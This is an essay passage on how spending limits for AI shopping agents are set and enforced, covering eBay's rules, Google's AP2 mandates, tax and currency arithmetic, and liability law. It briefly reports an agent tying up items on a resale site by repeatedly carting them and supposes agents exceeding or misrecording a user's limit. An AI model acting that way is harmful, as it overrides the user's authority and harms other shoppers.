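Inferring a limit saves the user trouble, and asking for one is far from perfect. People overstate their limits when the purchase is hypothetical, and numbers they have just seen can change their answers. An agent can improve on a doubtful answer by combining it with an estimate based on the user's behavior. Suppose B's stated limits are typically off by $15 and the agent's estimates by $20, with independent errors that average zero. The best combination weights each source by the inverse of its squared typical error, which gives her stated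 limit 64 percent and the agent's estimate 36 percent. If she says $100 and the agent estimates $80 from her past behavior, the combined figure is about $93, with a typical error of $12.

The agent shouldn't replace her limit with the lower estimate, because she authorized $100. It can use the estimate to decide when to check with her, for example by asking before it pays $97. If her history had suggested $120 instead, the agent still wouldn't be authorized to pay more than $100, but it could ask whether she would consider a grinder at $105.

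Inference is safest when the agent needs only a lower bound on the buyer's limit. Suppose B has bought the same coffee beans herself for $14, $15 and $16 over the past three months, and a shop now offers them for $13. The agent doesn't need to know the most she would pay, because she has already paid more than $13. At $19, her history doesn't show whether she would accept the price, so the agent should ask. Even at $13, it needs to know that she is running low, because having bought one bag doesn't mean she wants another, as with the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal.

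The used grinder is a much worse case for inference. B has bought few grinders, her limit depends on what the shop charges this week, and a private seller may not take returns. A few dozen answers about clothes probably wouldn't help either. The agent should ask her, because avoiding a mistake of $10 or $20 is worth a few seconds of her time.

Even for the coffee beans, more than half of the labels in Shimizu and colleagues' most favorable cases suggest that B may want the final say. An agent can settle that by asking her once, the first time, whether it may reorder things she has bought before at or below a price she has already paid. Her answer would cover many later purchases without the agent having to estimate her exact limit for any of them.

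## Products in use: how limits are set, enforced and exceeded

When B tells a program that she will pay no more than $80, that limit protects her only if something checks the price against it before the money leaves her account. On eBay, the auction software does this. If she gives the limit to a shopping agent that has her card details, the agent may be the only check. Newer payment systems for agents let her approve a limit that a wallet or card network must check before it releases the payment.

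### What eBay promises a bidder

eBay undertakes to bid only up to the user's maximum, and to tell her when someone outbids her so that she can decide whether to raise it. On its Canadian site, the bid increment runs from 5 cents for prices under $1 to $100 for prices of $5,000 and up.

The maximum also commits the bidder. eBay's *Retracting a bid* lists three grounds for withdrawing: the seller has significantly changed the description, the bidder can't reach the seller, or the bidder accidentally entered the wrong amount, such as $200 instead of $20. When less than 12 hours remain, she can withdraw on these grounds only within an hour of bidding. In some categories, including trading cards, she also needs the seller's agreement.

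So if B types $800 instead of $80 on the second day of a week-long auction, she can correct it. If she makes the same mistake ten seconds before the end, she has only those ten seconds to correct it. If she deliberately bids $95 and regrets it the next morning, she has no ground for retracting the bid. She can ask the seller to cancel it, but the seller can refuse.

eBay is also experimenting with the fixed deadline that makes sniping possible. eBay's *How bidding works*, on the Australian site, describes a test in which a bid in the last two minutes extends the auction by two minutes, for selected trading cards. Amazon's old auctions gave a rival ten minutes to respond. Two minutes is enough for an incremental bidder who is watching the auction, but perhaps not for one who is still working out what the card is worth to him.

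### Other companies' agents

eBay's own proxy can bid while the user is asleep, but an outside agent generally can't. In December 2025, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, eBay published a policy for robots and agents that prohibited "buy-for-me agents". The user agreement followed, with new wording that took effect on February 20, 2026, as PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* reported. It forbids "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review" unless eBay has given permission.

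eBay's explicit ban on AI "buy for me" agents was a smaller change than the headlines suggested. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old and new terms side by side, and the old terms already prohibited robots and other automated access without permission. Read literally, both versions also cover sniping services.

For B, this rules out some strategies that auction theory recommends. An agent could keep her maximum from the auction site by answering each new price with "stay" or "quit", but she can't use one on eBay without the company's permission. Without it, she has to give eBay her maximum or bid by hand.

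Even agents that only look at listings may lose access. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, November 2026) summarizes a Verge report about a reader whose Muse agent had compiled a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay for several weeks, until it could no longer retrieve the listings. When The Verge tried it, Muse sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. An agent working from such a copy might compare the user's limit with an outdated price. eBay told The Verge that it had no blanket ban and allowed some agent-assisted navigation, but it didn't explain why Muse had lost access.

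Among other retailers, Amazon blocks outside agents entirely, Target blocks them in some cases, and Shopify has opened a catalog of a billion listings to agents that buy for shoppers. An agent told to "buy it wherever it's cheapest" can therefore choose only among the shops that admit it.

Apetrei also describes a problem that no price limit could prevent. In October 2026, The Verge found that Muse could hold items on The RealReal, a site for secondhand designer goods, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. The agent spent nothing, but other shoppers presumably couldn't buy the items while Muse held them. The RealReal updated its bot controls after the report.

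### Checkout inside an assistant

Allouah and colleagues note that in September 2025 OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which let people buy from within ChatGPT. OpenAI retreated from the feature in 2026. Shimizu and colleagues cite a Forbes article on the retreat and describe uptake of checkout on such platforms as limited so far.

Google's assistants have one feature that buys on a store's own website at the user's direction and another that lets the user buy from the merchant without leaving Gemini or Google's AI Mode search.

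If an assistant shows the user the final bill and waits for her approval, it doesn't need her limit, because she can compare the bill with it herself without telling anyone what it is. She has to state a limit only if she wants the assistant to buy while she is away, for example when a price drops overnight. Google has designed a payment protocol for such purchases but still places them in the "near future".

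### A limit in a prompt and a limit in a payment

When a user writes "spend no more than $80" to an agent that has her card, the limit is a sentence that the model has to remember and apply. Recent models usually do. When only one product in Allouah and colleagues' mock store fit a stated budget, the newest models of 2025 almost always chose it. But the test had 50 trials for each product category, and even a run without errors is still consistent with an error rate of a few percent. The agents also didn't have to account for coupons or delivery charges, as agents did in the JD.com shopping tests.

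A payment limit, by contrast, doesn't depend on the model remembering it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is an open set of rules for recording and checking such limits. In the current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, Google assumes that the shopping agent may itself be an attacker, and requires everyone who checks a limit to use ordinary deterministic code, which gives the same answer every time.

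AP2 records the user's permission in two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Earlier descriptions of AP2, such as one by PayPal, refer to a previous version with a Cart Mandate, an Intent Mandate and a Payment Mandate.

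AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a worked example in which an agent buys a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The permission amounts to this:

| What the permission fixes | In the example |
|---|---|
| Price | $0 to $200, in US dollars |
| Who may receive the money | One named shop |
| What the agent may buy | One pair of the sneakers, women's size 9 |
| How long the permission lasts | One hour |
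| Which agent may use it | The one that holds a particular cryptographic key |

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps for a user who won't be there when the agent buys:

1. The agent drafts both mandates. A separate screen, which must not run on a language model, shows them to the user, and she approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint.
2. The agent goes shopping. The merchant prepares a bill and signs it, which fixes the price at $199.
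3. The agent signs a final payment mandate for $199 and sends it, with the user's original permission, to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet.
4. The credential provider tests the payment against every limit. If all of them hold, it releases a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the items against the checkout mandate and requests the money. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this bill.

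### One dollar over

In the example, a payment of exactly $200 would go through. The credential provider must return an error instead of the token if the payment is $201, regardless of the agent's reasons for spending more.

What happens next depends on which error the checker returns. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines one error for a mandate that doesn't approve the purchase, which ends the attempt. It defines another for when the checker can't confirm that the payment meets the limits, which lets the user return and approve the bill directly. A $201 bill most naturally fits the first, but a wallet company would have an obvious reason to prefer the second, since many users would gladly pay the extra dollar.

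That choice affects how firm the limit is. If every failed payment produces a message such as "Your agent found it for $201. Approve?", the cap becomes the price above which the system asks for approval. Many of Yan's participants approved such requests. A user who wants $200 to be final would need a way to refuse them in advance.

### Limits on repeated purchases

With AP2, a buyer can also limit the total for a series of payments. Suppose B lets an agent reorder coffee beans once a month for a year, at up to $16 a bag and $150 in all. Nine bags at $16 cost $144. The credential provider must refuse a tenth at that price, even though it is within the limit for one bag, because it would bring the total to $160. AP2 requires the provider to keep a running total so that it can enforce this limit.

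The checkout mandate adds a control that a price cap can't provide, because it requires the items on the bill to match the items the user approved, in kind and number. A cap could hardly have stopped the $12 travel insurance in Yan's experiment without also stopping the ride to the airport. Under AP2's rule, if the user had approved only the ride, a merchant would have to reject a bill that listed insurance as a separate item, whatever the total.

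The list of approved shops helps in a similar way. In one of Shimizu and colleagues' tests, the product cost 60 percent of the shopper's ceiling but came from a seller with no ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought it, while the models most inclined to buy did so 93 to 100 percent of the time. A list of approved shops would have blocked those purchases, which the price limit allowed.

The user has to know roughly what she wants before she can approve a list of items. AP2 suits an instruction such as "buy these shoes when they drop below $100", because the shoes already have a product number. If she instead asks for "a good used coffee grinder", there is no product number yet, so the agent could first collect a few suitable listings and ask her to approve those, or the merchant could require her to come back and confirm the purchase.

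### Shipping, tax and currency

A limit can hold exactly and still let the user pay more than she intended, if it covers only part of the cost. On eBay, sales tax in most US states comes on top of the bid, as shipping does. If T is the most the bidder will pay in total, s is the shipping fee and t is the tax rate, and the tax applies to both the item and the shipping, the highest bid she should enter is

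b = T / (1 + t) − s.

With a total limit of $90, shipping of $10 and 8 percent tax on both the price and shipping, she can enter at most $73.33. If she entered $80 and had to pay all of it, the grinder would cost her $97.20.

AP2's price range applies to the payment amount, so it covers any shipping and tax the merchant puts on the bill. It can't cover costs charged separately, such as import duty that a courier collects at the door.

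The payment must also be in the same currency as the limit. An agent with a $200 limit can't pay a €150 bill, even if €150 is worth less than $200. This avoids arguments about which exchange rate to use, but it leaves the user to allow for exchange rates and card fees when she sets the limit. If she sets a limit of €100 when a euro costs $1.10, and her card charges a 3 percent fee on foreign purchases, a €100 payment will cost her $113.30, or more if the euro rises before the agent buys.

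### What the signature leaves open

AP2 does not specify how the agent learns what the user wants. The agent drafts the mandate, so if B says "around $80" and the agent writes $95, the credential provider will enforce $95. B can catch the error on the screen where she approves the figure, but only if she reads it. A mandate can also be valid without a price limit.

The agent's checkers may be less independent of it than their separate roles suggest, because AP2 allows one company to fill several roles, or all of them. The company that supplies the agent can also run the approval screen and the wallet, and in one arrangement it signs the mandate itself after the user consents. AP2 requires that company to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach. A bank or card network with its own copy of the limit would add a check that doesn't depend on that company being careful.

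A program can also misread a limit if the units are unclear. AP2 defines the price range in whole cents, so the sneaker example records $200 as 20000. But a shorter example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number and would be about a dollar if read as cents. The rule for total budgets states no unit, and its example is 1000.00. A program that compared a $199 payment, recorded as 19900, directly with that budget would refuse it. Reading 20000 as dollars would be worse, because it would turn a $200 limit into $20,000.

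AP2 partly protects the user's limit from the seller. The checkout mandate that the merchant receives contains no price cap, and the merchant has already signed a bill by the time anyone checks the payment mandate. But the merchant's payment processor also receives the payment mandates, and AP2 lets a merchant act as its own processor. Such a merchant could learn that a customer who paid $199 had been willing to pay $200, or $300, and remember it for her next visit, as an auctioneer could under Vickrey's rule.

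Few shoppers have relied on any of this yet. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, for further work. Lumar, which sells website analysis, found early pilots in July 2026 but no verified use by outside companies in live sales.

### How much authority people grant

In a survey cited by Shimizu and colleagues, which the consulting firm Accenture conducted with 25,590 respondents, only about one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

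With so many respondents, chance alone would move that figure by less than a point if the sample were random. How people understood the questions matters more. Someone who refuses to let an agent "complete a purchase" may be picturing a laptop, and might let it buy a $13 bag of coffee with free returns. The answers were also hypothetical, and people could become more or less willing to delegate after using an agent for a few months.

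Still, Yan's participants and Shimizu and colleagues' annotators also mostly preferred to be asked first. If those preferences carry over to real shopping, many users will want an agent that searches, compares and fills the cart, then waits for approval. These users don't have to tell the agent their limits, although it may still ask for a rough figure to narrow the search.

### Who bears the loss

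Suppose B told her agent to stop at $80 and it bought the grinder for $95. If the agent were a person, US law would generally give B a claim against him for the resulting loss. The seller could still hold her to the price if she had led the seller to believe that the agent had authority to agree to it. A limit the seller had no way of knowing about wouldn't normally release her.

Software can't owe B that duty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, even if it malfunctions in a way that person didn't foresee. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows programs to form a contract that no person has reviewed. B would therefore probably owe the seller $95. She would have to seek the extra $15 from the company that supplied the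 agent, and her chances of recovering it would depend heavily on the company's terms of service.

The same act lets individuals cancel some mistaken transactions. If B typed the wrong quantity into a shop's automated order form and the form gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel by acting promptly and returning the goods. But the rule was written for an individual's own error in dealing with the other side's program, and it doesn't clearly cover an error by a program she chose to use.

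Card rules may not help much either. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but a purchase by someone with her actual or apparent authority counts as authorized. With debit cards, payments by a person she gave the card to count as authorized until she tells the bank otherwise. Both rules were written with people who borrow or steal cards in mind, and it is uncertain how a court would apply them to a program that had permission to spend $80 and spent $95.

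A signed mandate would make some of these disputes easier to settle. If a wallet company released $201 against a $200 limit, the record would show that it had failed to make a check that AP2 requires. AP2 provides this evidence but leaves liability to the card networks and the law.

The same record can also count against the user. If B gave her agent a limit of $80, but it wrote $95 and she approved the screen without reading it, the merchant could produce a mandate for $95 with her consent. The mandate doesn't include the conversation in which she said $80, so she would need her own copy of that conversation to show that the agent got the number wrong.
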